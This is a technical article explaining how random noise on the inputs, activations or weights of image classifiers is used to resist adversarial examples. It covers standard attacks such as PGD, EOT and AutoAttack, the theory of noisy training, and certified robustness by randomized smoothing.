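# Random Noise in Neural Network Weights and Activations as a Defence Against Adversarial Examples

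## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and noise layers

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture, computes a score for each class on a fixed list and predicts the class with the highest score. Most image classifiers are neural networks, which are chains of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums. The values passed from one layer to the next are called activations. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability.

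An attacker can often change a neural network's answer by changing an image's pixels very slightly in a well-chosen direction. One family of defences adds random numbers to the network's input, activations or weights and draws new ones each time the network runs, so that the attacker faces a slightly different network on each run. Researchers disagree about whether this noise makes the network harder to fool or only disrupts how the standard attacks choose a direction.

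### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Szegedy and colleagues named the altered images adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). The most famous one appeared a year later in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, where Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the pixel values of a panda photograph by 0.007 in their network's units, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The network labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still uses the pair to introduce the subject.

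A precise definition of an adversarial example must limit the change to the image, because otherwise the attacker could replace it with an image of another class. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, start from an image $x$ that the classifier correctly assigns to class $c$. An adversarial example is then any valid image $z$ that lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ and that the classifier assigns to a different class. The distance $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget.

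The changes an attacker can make within a given budget depend on how distance is measured. Carlini and Wagner describe the usual measures in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016): $L_0$ counts the altered pixels, $L_2$ is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. Work on noise defences mostly uses $L_\infty$ with a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. The attacker may then change every red, green and blue value in the picture, but none by more than 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255.

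Goodfellow and colleagues explain that such small perturbations are enough because their effects add up across many inputs. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights of average size $m$. Moving every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by $\epsilon m n$. A colour picture 32 pixels square has 3,072 values, so the sum changes by $3072\,\epsilon m$. If each value instead moves up or down by $\epsilon$ at random, most of the effects cancel, and if the weights are all of size $m$ the sum typically changes by only $\sqrt{3072}\,\epsilon m$, or about $55\,\epsilon m$. A network can therefore cope well with random noise and still fail on an adversarial perturbation of the same size.

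Most of the evidence on noise defences comes from two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (Street View House Numbers). Both contain colour images, 32 pixels square, in ten classes, so random guessing scores about 10%. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images of animals and vehicles. SVHN consists of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a particular attack with a particular budget, and the figure means very little unless both are stated.

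### How an attacker searches

A white-box attacker knows the whole network, including its weights. A black-box attacker sees only the network's outputs, or prepares the images on a substitute network in the hope that they will also fool the target. Nearly all white-box attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to raise the loss, and how fast the loss rises.

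The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues uses the entire perturbation budget in one step: $x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $y$ for the correct class. This takes little computation, but it is crude because the gradient at the starting point may be a poor guide to the loss farther away.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and computes a new gradient at each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. The update is

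$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\epsilon$ pulls any value that has left the budget back to its edge. On CIFAR-10 they used steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255, usually from a random starting point. They restarted the attack up to 100,000 times on single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, and they took this as a sign that attackers who rely on gradients would not do much better by other means.

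Carlini and Wagner's attack turns the problem round. It looks for the smallest change that works:

$$\min_\delta\; \|\delta\|_p + c\cdot f(x+\delta)$$

Here $f$ is zero or less exactly when the network gives the class the attacker wants. One good choice for $f$ is the amount by which the best competing score exceeds the score of the wanted class, cut off at zero. The constant $c$ sets the balance between keeping the change small and making it succeed, and the attacker searches for the smallest $c$ that succeeds. The attack produces a distance for each image, so some papers report the average distance instead of accuracy.

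All of these attacks have settings, and a defender who chooses them badly can make a defence look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to remove this choice. It runs two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one on the usual cross-entropy loss and one on a loss that ignores the overall scale of the scores. It also runs FAB, which looks for a minimal change, and Square Attack, a black-box random search. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. On one CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 81.3%, the cross-entropy version alone left 79.7% robust accuracy, which would have been exceptionally high, but the four attacks together left 40.2%. The cross-entropy version did poorly because the network's scores were so extreme that the gradient rounded to zero at almost every pixel value.

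*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the term "obfuscated gradients" to describe defences whose design produces this sort of failure. Such a defence hides useful gradients from the attacker, but the adversarial examples still exist. The symptoms listed in the paper include a one-step attack that beats a many-step attack and a black-box attack that beats a white-box one. Neither should happen if the stronger attack is working properly.

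### Adversarial training and its price

The obvious remedy is to train on attacked images. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

For each batch of images, the trainer runs PGD against the current weights (the inner maximisation), then updates the weights on the altered images (the outer minimisation). With seven PGD steps per batch, this takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

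Adversarial training improves robustness. In 2017, the larger CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept a robust accuracy of 56.1% under FGSM at a budget of 8/255, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. AutoAttack lowered this to 44.0% in 2020, a small drop after three years of better attacks, and many rival defences lost far more. However, adversarial training reduced clean accuracy to 87.3%, from 95.2% with ordinary training.

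In the one early test that compared them directly, random noise on the input was a poor substitute for the inner maximisation. Goodfellow and colleagues (2014) worked with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Their ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. Adversarial training reduced the error to 17.9%, while training with random noise of the same maximum size on every pixel gave an error of 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise.

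Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a case in which robustness unavoidably reduces clean accuracy. The label $y$ is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time, and $d$ weak features are Gaussian with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, a single weak feature barely helps predict the label, but the average of all of them predicts it more than 99% of the time, so ordinary training relies on the weak features. An attacker who can change each feature by up to $2\eta = 0.06$ can shift the mean of every weak feature to $-\eta y$, which makes the same average wrong more than 99% of the time.

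In this case, any classifier with clean accuracy $1-\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most $19\delta$, so one with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. A classifier that ignores the weak features has 95% clean and 95% robust accuracy, and adversarial training leads to this classifier. On this account, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy because the network has to stop using features that help predict the label but are easy for an attacker to manipulate.

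The construction assumes that no classifier is both very accurate and very robust. This is doubtful for photographs, which people seem to classify both accurately and robustly. But Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, proved for linear regression that training on perturbed examples can raise clean error even when a perfect and perfectly robust predictor exists and every perturbed example has the right label. They also proved that robust self-training avoids this increase in that setting, and on CIFAR-10 it reduced both clean and robust error. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, but some of that loss seems to come from the training method rather than the task.

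### Noise on the input, the activations and the weights

A noise layer adds random numbers to whatever passes through it. In the notation of *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (Dziedzic and Krishnan, 2020), the network is $f(x;\theta)$, and splitting it at some layer gives an early part $h$ and a late part $g$. Input noise gives $f(x+\eta;\theta)$, activation noise gives $g(h(x)+\eta)$, and weight noise gives $f(x;\theta+\eta)$. Input noise is the special case of activation noise added before the first layer. The random numbers $\eta$ usually come from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, and their standard deviation is the noise scale. A noise draw is one sample of all the random numbers in the network. Fixing the draw makes the network deterministic, so running a noisy network amounts to choosing a deterministic network at random.

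A single neuron is enough to show that the place matters. Give it weights (0.5, −0.25, 1) and inputs (2, 4, 1). Its output is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. Now add independent noise of standard deviation 0.1 to each input. Each bit of noise reaches the output multiplied by a weight, so the output has a standard deviation of

$$0.1\times\sqrt{0.5^2+0.25^2+1^2}\approx 0.11$$

Put the same noise on the weights instead, and each bit of it reaches the output multiplied by an input:

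$$0.1\times\sqrt{2^2+4^2+1^2}\approx 0.46$$

At the same noise scale, weight noise has four times as large an effect as input noise. With weight noise, the neuron's output falls below zero in about 1.5% of draws, and if the neuron passes on only positive outputs, as most do, it then passes on nothing. With input noise this practically never happens.

In the same neuron, doubling the inputs doubles the output to 2 but leaves the effect of the input noise at 0.11, so the noise matters half as much. Doubling the weights does the same to weight noise. Training can therefore defeat noise of a fixed scale by increasing the network's activations or weights. Goodfellow and colleagues found a similar problem when they applied adversarial perturbations to hidden layers, where networks with unbounded activations made those activations very large.

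Most layers in image networks are convolutions, which apply one small block of weights at every position of the image. Each draw of weight noise changes this block once, so the same noisy weights are used at every position, and commonly for every image in the batch. Activation noise is independent at each position. For a layer with 16 input channels, 16 output channels and 3 by 3 blocks on a 32 by 32 grid, weight noise needs 2,304 random numbers, while activation noise on the layer's input needs 16,384.

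This matters in the many networks that end by averaging each channel over all positions. On an 8 by 8 grid, averaging shrinks noise that is independent at each position by a factor of eight. If a weight draw has raised a channel at every position, averaging does not reduce that increase.

### What the designer has to choose

Designers must choose when to add noise as well as where. If they add it during training and remove it afterwards, the final network is deterministic, and any benefit must come from the trained weights. *An Empirical Investigation of Randomized Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Potdevin, Nowotka and Ganesh, 2019) considers only noise added at test time, because it requires no retraining and can therefore be added to a network already in service. However, the weights are then not adapted to the noise. Adding noise at both stages lets the weights adapt and also prevents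 an attacker from predicting the exact noise at test time.

A network that is noisy at test time can make predictions in two ways. A single-draw prediction uses one fresh noise draw, so the same image may be classified differently on different occasions. An averaged prediction takes the mean output over $n$ draws, which makes it steadier but requires $n$ times as much computation. Averaging also removes some of the unpredictability, because as $n$ grows the mean converges and the defence behaves more like one fixed function that an attacker can study.

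The designer can set the noise scale by hand or have the network learn it. Random Self-Ensemble (RSE, 2018) uses a hand-set scale and adds activation noise before every convolution. In *Parametric Noise Injection* (PNI; Rakin, He and Fan, 2018), each layer learns its own scale during adversarial training.

*Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Gu and Rigazio, 2014), one of the earliest proposals, added Gaussian noise of a fixed scale to networks already trained on MNIST and averaged the predictions over 20 draws. It used "L1" for noise on the input layer and "L\*" for noise on the input and all hidden layers; these labels do not refer to distances. With L\* noise of scale 0.1, the convolutional network recovered the right answer on more than 35% of adversarial examples, with a small loss of accuracy on clean inputs. However, the attacker had computed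 these examples against the network without noise, and Gu and Rigazio observed that one can always compute new adversarial examples against a network that includes the added defence.

They also added noise during training and measured how large a change the attacker then needed. For one of their fully connected networks, the average distortion rose slightly, from 0.087 to 0.095 with L1 noise and to 0.099 with L\* noise, while the clean error rose from about 1.6% to 1.8% and 2.0% respectively.

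Potdevin and colleagues, who had no reference code to consult, pointed out that by noise on a hidden layer Gu and Rigazio could have meant noise on the weights, on the sums that enter the nonlinear function, or on the values that leave it. They chose the weights, partly because that was easy to implement. On their much larger network, a tolerable scale for input noise alone was 2.46, where pixel values run to 255. For L\*, which added noise to the weights as well and used one scale for both, they had to reduce the scale to 0.00047. Input noise is negligible at that level, so their L\* effectively tests weight noise, not activation noise.

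### Averaging over the noise: EOT

PGD relies on the gradient coming from the same network that will classify the final image. Noise that is redrawn on every forward pass changes the network, so the gradient differs somewhat from one step to the next. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner define a white-box attacker on a random defence as one who knows the distribution of the noise but not the draw that the defender will use. This attacker needs an image that fools the network on most draws, and the gradient from one draw is only a noisy estimate of the direction that would achieve this.

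The usual answer is expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, invented for another purpose. They wanted physical objects that fool a classifier from any angle, and they produced a 3D-printed turtle that a network took for a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. Their method optimises the average result over many random viewpoints. Replace the viewpoints by noise draws $\omega$, and the same method applies to a noisy network $f_\omega$:

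$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_\omega\big[L(f_\omega(x),y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[\nabla_x L(f_\omega(x),y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L(f_{\omega_i}(x),y)$$

At each step, the attack runs the network $n$ times with fresh noise each time, averages the $n$ gradients, and moves along the result. The rest of PGD is unchanged.

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, and averaging over noise draws makes that sign more reliable. Suppose the gradient for some pixel value is normally distributed across draws, with a mean of +1 and a standard deviation of 5. A single draw then gives the right sign 58% of the time, barely better than chance, while the average of 20 draws gives it 81% of the time. The error shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of draws, so each further improvement takes more draws than the last. Twenty PGD steps with 20 draws each already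 take 400 gradient computations per image.

The formula above suits a defender who predicts from a single noise draw. If the defender averages predictions over several draws, the attacker should average the outputs before computing the loss, because the loss of the mean output is not in general the same as the mean of the losses.

AutoAttack's version for random defences follows the same plan. Croce and Hein average 20 gradients at every step of the two PGD attacks, and Square Attack keeps a change only if it helps on average over 20 runs of the network. They leave out FAB because it returns images almost exactly on the boundary between two classes, where the next noise draw can easily return the prediction to the original class.

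## Theory: what training with noise does, and what averaging over noise can guarantee

Training with noise changes a network's weights, and averaging over noise at test time turns those weights into a different classifier. According to approximate analyses, training with noise tends to produce flatter networks. Averaging over noise can guarantee that no small change to an image will alter the classifier's answer. But the proofs require noise in particular places, and on CIFAR-10 they usually cover only changes much smaller than the standard perturbation budget allows.

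### Small noise acts as a penalty on curvature

Take one training image and one noise layer, and write $\ell(\eta)$ for the loss when the layer adds the noise $\eta$. If the noise is small, a second-order expansion gives

$$\ell(\eta)\approx \ell(0)+\eta^{\top}\nabla\ell(0)+\tfrac12\,\eta^{\top}H\,\eta$$

The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the noised values, so it measures how sharply the loss curves. Over many draws the linear term averages to zero, because the noise has mean zero. The entries of $\eta$ are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, so only the diagonal of $H$ contributes to the last term:

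$$\mathbb{E}_\eta[\ell(\eta)]\approx \ell(0)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)$$

Liu, Cheng and colleagues showed in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* that, for RSE, training with small noise is on average like training without noise on a loss with an added penalty of half the noise variance times the trace of the Hessian.

A logistic classifier with a single input $x$ and a weight of 5 shows how large the penalty is. For an image with label +1, the margin is $m=5x$, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and the second derivative of the loss with respect to $x$ is $25\,p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, half the variance is 0.005. At the decision boundary, $p$ is 0.5 and the penalty is $0.005\times25\times0.25\approx0.031$. At a margin of 3, $p$ is about 0.953 and the penalty is about 0.006. The exact increases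 in the average loss are 0.030 and 0.006, so the expansion is a good approximation here.

### Curvature is not slope

Liu and colleagues then concluded that noisy training is equivalent to penalising the Lipschitz constant of the loss, which is the maximum rate at which the loss can change between any two inputs. If this constant is small, a small adversarial change to the input can raise the loss only slightly, so the equivalence would be a good argument for robustness.

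To derive this, they assume that the loss is convex in the noised values. The trace then lies between the largest entry of $H$ and $d$ times that entry, where $d$ is the number of noised values. They then replace the trace with the Lipschitz constant.

This step fails because the loss of a deep network is not generally convex in its input or activations. Where the loss curves downwards, the trace can be negative, and noise then lowers the average loss. The step would fail even if the loss were convex, because second derivatives measure how fast the slope changes, not how steep it is. For example, $100x$ is convex and very steep, but it has no curvature, so noise on $x$ leaves its average unchanged. The two bounds on the trace are also far apart, since $d$ is 3,072 for noise on a CIFAR-10 image.

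The logistic classifier shows that the penalty and the Lipschitz constant can even move in opposite directions. The Lipschitz constant of its loss equals the weight, 5. For the image at $x=0.6$, the margin is 3 and the penalty is 0.0056. Doubling the weight to 10 doubles the Lipschitz constant, but the penalty for the same image falls to 0.0012 because the classifier is much more confident.

A weaker claim survives for the usual cross-entropy loss. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, separated out the part of the penalty that comes from the curvature of the loss in the final class scores, and put everything else into a remainder. For cross-entropy this part is never negative. Multiplied out for a single noise layer, their general formula becomes

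$$R=\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_c p_c\,\|g_c-\bar g\|^2,\qquad \bar g=\sum_c p_c\,g_c$$

where $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$ and $g_c$ is the gradient of its score with respect to the noised values. With two classes this is $\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,p(1-p)\,\|g_1-g_2\|^2$, which matches the logistic example.

So noisy training penalises the slope $\|g_1-g_2\|$, which matters to an attacker because it is how fast the gap between the two scores closes in the steepest direction. But the factor $p(1-p)$ nearly removes the penalty wherever the network is confident, and the penalty applies only at the training images, so it doesn't limit the slope elsewhere.

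Camuto and colleagues checked that $R$ captures most of the effect. In six-layer networks with 256 units per layer, $R$ exceeded the remainder on CIFAR-10 at all 250 random initialisations, with noise variances from 0.1 to 4, and it stayed larger through the first 100 training steps. On SVHN, networks trained with $R$ in place of noise and networks trained with noise of variance 0.1 had almost the same test loss throughout training. These results are good evidence that $R$ describes what noise does to training, at least in fairly small networks, but they aren't evidence about attacks.

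Noise at a given layer penalises only the slope of the computation after it. If every layer has noise, training flattens the last layers most, because they come after all of it. If only an inner layer has noise, nothing in $R$ restrains the layers before it, even though an attacker's change to the pixels has to pass through those layers first.

Weight noise penalises sensitivity to the pixels even less directly. In the logistic classifier, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the weight is $x^2p(1-p)$, so the weight, which is the slope an attacker exploits, enters only through $p$. In a deeper network, noise on the weights of a fully connected layer penalises the slope of the layers after it, multiplied by the size of the activations entering that layer. Training can reduce this penalty by shrinking those activations, without making the network less sensitive to the image.

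### Why averaged predictions stay accurate

RSE trains on one noise draw at a time but predicts from an average over several. Liu and colleagues justified the mismatch with Jensen's inequality. Let $p_\eta(y)$ be the probability that the network gives the correct class under the draw $\eta$. Because $-\log$ is a convex function,

$$\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[-\log p_\eta(y)\big]\;\ge\;-\log\,\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[p_\eta(y)\big]$$

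The left side is the loss that training minimises, and the right side is the loss of the averaged prediction. Suppose the correct class gets a probability of 0.9 under one noise draw and 0.5 under another. The two losses average 0.40, while the mean probability of 0.7 has a loss of 0.36.

This also limits the error rate. An averaged prediction can be wrong only if the correct class has a mean probability of at most one half, so its loss is at least $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If the single-draw loss averages 0.1 over a set of images, the averaged prediction therefore misclassifies at most about 14% of them.

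The inequality above is the useful part of Liu and colleagues' derivation. Their final step replaces the correct class with the class that has the highest average score. The result then bounds the network's uncertainty about its prediction, but a network can be highly confident in a wrong prediction.

Jensen's inequality also holds for attacked images, but ordinary noisy training lowers the average loss over the noise only on clean ones. The argument therefore explains why a network trained with noise can stay accurate on clean images when it averages its predictions, but it gives no reason to expect robustness to attacks.

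### A certificate from noise on the input

The guarantees come from a different argument, which doesn't depend on how anyone trained the network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, take any base classifier $f$ and build a smoothed classifier from it. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise of scale $\sigma$ to the image and returns the class that $f$ is most likely to output. Suppose $f$ outputs the top class with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every image within an $L_2$ distance of

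$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. With $\sigma=0.25$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius is $0.125\times(1.28+1.28)\approx0.32$.

The proof considers the worst base classifier that fits the measured probabilities. Moving the image by $\delta$ moves the cloud of noisy images by $\delta$. In the two-class case, the classifier whose probability of outputting the top class falls most has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, and that probability falls to $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big)$. In the example, it is 0.74 at a distance of 0.16 and exactly one half at 0.32, where the vote can change. Because the base classifier could be this one, the two probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

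Using more information about the smoothed classifier can give a larger certified radius. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) uses the norm of the gradient of the top-class probability as well as the probability itself, and derives the best certificate possible from the two.

A radius of 0.32 is small compared with the size of attacks common in work on noise defences. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an $L_2$ length of $\sqrt{3072}\times8/255\approx1.74$. The certificate in the example guarantees safety only against $L_\infty$ budgets up to about 1.5/255. For the same noise to give a radius of 1.74, the runner-up class could be predicted on no more than about two draws in a trillion.

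Cohen and colleagues can only estimate these probabilities by sampling. They use 100,000 draws of noise per image, with a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. Even if all 100,000 draws agree, the largest radius they can certify at $\sigma=0.25$ is about 0.95. More noise raises this limit but lowers accuracy. In their 2019 experiments on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, a network with 67% clean accuracy had 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. At radius 3, the best certified accuracy was 12%, from a network with 44% clean accuracy.

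Araujo, Meunier and colleagues (2020), in *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples*, compare the set of all changes within an $L_2$ budget with the set of all changes within an $L_\infty$ budget, choosing the budgets so that the two sets have equal volume. They prove that the fraction the sets share shrinks towards zero as the number of pixels grows. Their argument treats changes as if they were spread evenly over these sets, which is not how attackers choose them, but it explains why a defence against one kind of change need not work against the other.

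Because the theorem assumes nothing about $f$, the base classifier may be random. The theorem therefore covers a network with noise on its inner activations or weights, as long as the input also has Gaussian noise. The certified robustness then comes entirely from the input noise. RSE meets this condition because its first noise layer acts on the image. It averages probabilities instead of counting votes, but Cohen and colleagues cite a later result that gives the same radius for averaged probabilities. One could therefore certify an RSE network, although Liu and colleagues offered no such proof.

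The certificate applies to the vote over noise draws, not to the prediction from a single draw, which may be wrong almost half the time at the edge of the certified radius. The exact vote cannot be computed in practice, so the algorithm estimates it by sampling and abstains when the count is close. An attacker can therefore cause an abstention by finding an image on which the vote is nearly tied.

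### Noise at an inner layer

The first guarantee of this kind already allowed noise inside the network. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, borrowed a definition from database privacy, where an algorithm counts as private if changing one record barely changes the distribution of its outputs. They treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records. A noisy network $A$ satisfies the definition if, for any two images $x$ and $x'$ within the attack budget and any set $S$ of outputs,

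$$P(A(x)\in S)\le e^{\kappa}\,P(A(x')\in S)+\beta$$

with small $\kappa$ and $\beta$. Each class's expected score then obeys the same inequality. If the top class's expected score exceeds $e^{2\kappa}$ times the runner-up's by more than $(1+e^{\kappa})\beta$, no attack within the budget can change which class has the highest expected score. This guarantee covers the averaged prediction, which the defender again has to estimate from many draws.

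The inequality still holds after later layers, because anything computed from a private output is also private. Earlier layers can stretch a small change to the image into a large change at the noise layer, so the noise scale must grow in proportion to their sensitivity, the largest factor by which they can stretch a change. The sensitivity is 1 for noise added to the image itself, and for noise added after a first linear layer, with changes measured in $L_2$, it is the layer's largest singular value. Deeper in the network, one has to bound the sensitivity by multiplying the bounds of successive layers, and the product quickly becomes too loose to be useful. No skip connection may carry activations around the noise layer, because later layers would then receive the signal without noise.

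Lecuyer and colleagues also found that unconstrained training increases the sensitivity of the layers before the noise, which voids the guarantee. They prevented this by resetting the early weights to a sensitivity of at most 1 after every training step. The penalty $R$ does not prevent it, because it does not constrain those layers.

Lecuyer and colleagues' method certifies only small radii. With input noise of 0.25 and scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the best choice of $\kappa$ and $\beta$ gives a radius of about 0.10, less than a third of what Cohen and colleagues' formula gives. On CIFAR-10, Lecuyer and colleagues certified 60% accuracy against $L_2$ changes of length 0.1, but clean accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points. They judged their bounds for $L_\infty$ attacks too loose for a practical defence.

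*Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (Zeng, Su and Huang, 2021) applied the sharper formula at an inner layer. If the vote is safe against changes of length $R_z$ at the noise layer, and the earlier layers stretch distances by at most a factor $K$, then the vote is safe against changes of length $R_z/K$ to the image. With the radius of 0.32 from the example and $K=4$, the guaranteed radius for the image is 0.08.

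Zeng and colleagues built the early layers from orthogonal convolutions, which preserve lengths, so $K$ is 1 by design. They added the noise after these layers, so each draw had to run only through the later ones. This cut the time to certify a CIFAR-10 image from about 12 seconds to 8, but certified performance fell by 5.93% at a noise scale of 0.25 and by 1.50% at a scale of 1.

### A guarantee for single draws

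Many noise defences take no vote across noise draws and average over too few draws, if any, to be treated as averaged classifiers. *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2019) analyses predictions made from a single draw. The analysis covers noise at any layer and from any distribution in the exponential family, a large class that includes the Gaussian, provided the distribution's density is smooth enough.

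They first bound how far an attack can shift the distribution of the network's outputs, measured by a quantity called Rényi divergence. For Gaussian noise with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the divergence is at most

$$D=\frac{\lambda\,\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest change that the attack can cause at the noise layer and $\lambda\ge1$ selects the version of the divergence. As with Lecuyer and colleagues, only the layers before the noise matter. A second theorem then limits the accuracy an attacker can take away:

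$$\text{loss of accuracy}\;\le\;1-e^{-D}\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[e^{-H(x)}\big]$$

Here $H(x)$ is the entropy of the network's random answer for image $x$, which is zero if every draw gives the same class.

The theorem is general but loose. One example is a network that outputs probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 on every image, with input noise of 0.25, an attack of length 0.32, and $\lambda=1$. Here $D$ is about 0.82, and the theorem allows accuracy to fall by up to 68 percentage points. The worst-case formula of Cohen and colleagues allows a fall of only 40 points for the same network, from 90% to 50%. Even with no attack, when $D$ is zero, the theorem allows a loss of 28 points.

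Däubener and Fischer (2022) note in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* that a gradient attack can also fail outside a certified radius because the defender's random draw differs from the attacker's.

### Why these theorems do not certify weight noise

All these proofs rely on the same idea. The noise forms a cloud around the values it perturbs. The attack moves the centre of the cloud, but the clouds for the clean and attacked images overlap enough to keep the answers similar. The cloud must have the same shape for both images and some width in every direction in which the attack could move it.

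Weight noise meets neither condition. A layer's inputs multiply the noise in its weights, so the shape of the noise distribution at the layer's output changes when the attacker changes the image.

Weight noise in a convolution can move the outputs in far fewer directions than there are outputs, because all positions share the same noisy weights. In the first layer of a CIFAR-10 network, a 3 by 3 filter on three colour channels has 27 weights and produces 1,024 outputs. The noise can move these outputs in at most 27 independent directions, and the attacker can move them in others. In the general Gaussian form of Pinot and colleagues' bound, the denominator contains the smallest noise variance in any direction. That variance is zero here, so the bound is infinite.

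A typical weight-noise defence adds no noise to the input, doesn't limit the sensitivity of its early layers, and is tested against $L_\infty$ perturbations of up to 8/255, so the evidence for its robustness is entirely experimental. The lack of a guarantee doesn't prove that weight noise is useless, and someone may yet find a certificate that takes the structure of the noise into account.

### Noise shaped like the attack

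Most of this theory uses noise of equal size in every direction. If the noise has covariance $C$ instead, the training penalty becomes $\tfrac12\mathrm{Tr}(CH)$, so a designer can choose the directions in which training flattens the network.

Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, supporting it with a geometric argument rather than a certificate. They argue that noise along the directions in which attacks move the activations should push the decision boundary away from the training images, while less noise in the directions that separate the classes should keep the classes from overlapping.

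They recorded how attacks changed the activations of a small network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. They then froze the early layers and retrained the later ones on clean images, adding Gaussian noise to the activations with the same covariance as the recorded changes. With this noise at the second convolution, accuracy was 54% under AutoPGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD in AutoAttack, at an attack strength of 0.10. Noise with the same total variance spread equally in all directions gave 26%. At the first convolution, matching the covariance had no advantage, giving 49% compared with 50% for noise spread equally.

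Preble and colleagues also measured the covariance on images with plain Gaussian noise instead of attacked ones. The network then did slightly worse against weak AutoPGD attacks (69% versus 72% at strength 0.04) and better against strong ones (33% versus 25% at strength 0.18). The expansion suggests that this works because, to first order, activation noise with this covariance affects the later layers just as noise on the image would. The covariance reflects how the early layers stretch any change to the pixels. Noise of equal size in every direction at an inner layer misses this stretching, which Lecuyer and colleagues also had to bound before they could prove a guarantee.

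## Theory: why an attack computed on one noise draw can miss the next

Outside a certified radius, an attack can still miss because the defender's noise draws differ from the attacker's. Even then, a better-aimed perturbation of the same size may work. The dispute over noise defences therefore depends largely on how much protection this mismatch gives and how much computation an attacker needs to undo it.

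### Margin, slope and angle

Däubener and Fischer turned the mismatch into a condition in 2022. Suppose the defender averages the network's outputs over a set of draws $I$. The margin $m_I(x)$ is the score of the correct class minus the score of one wrong class. If the scores are linear in the image, a perturbation $\delta$ computed on other draws changes the margin to

$$m_I(x+\delta)=m_I(x)-\|\nabla m_I\|\,\|\delta\|\cos\alpha$$

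where $\alpha$ is the angle between $\delta$ and the direction in which the defender's margin falls fastest. The prediction survives exactly when, for every wrong class, either $\cos\alpha\le0$ or

$$\|\delta\|_2<\frac{m_I(x)}{\|\nabla m_I\|_2\,\cos\alpha}$$

Large margins and short gradients also protect deterministic networks, but noise additionally affects the angle between the attack and the gradient. With a margin of 1 and a gradient of length 2, a perfectly aimed attack needs a length of 0.5 to succeed, while one that is 60 degrees off needs a length of 1.

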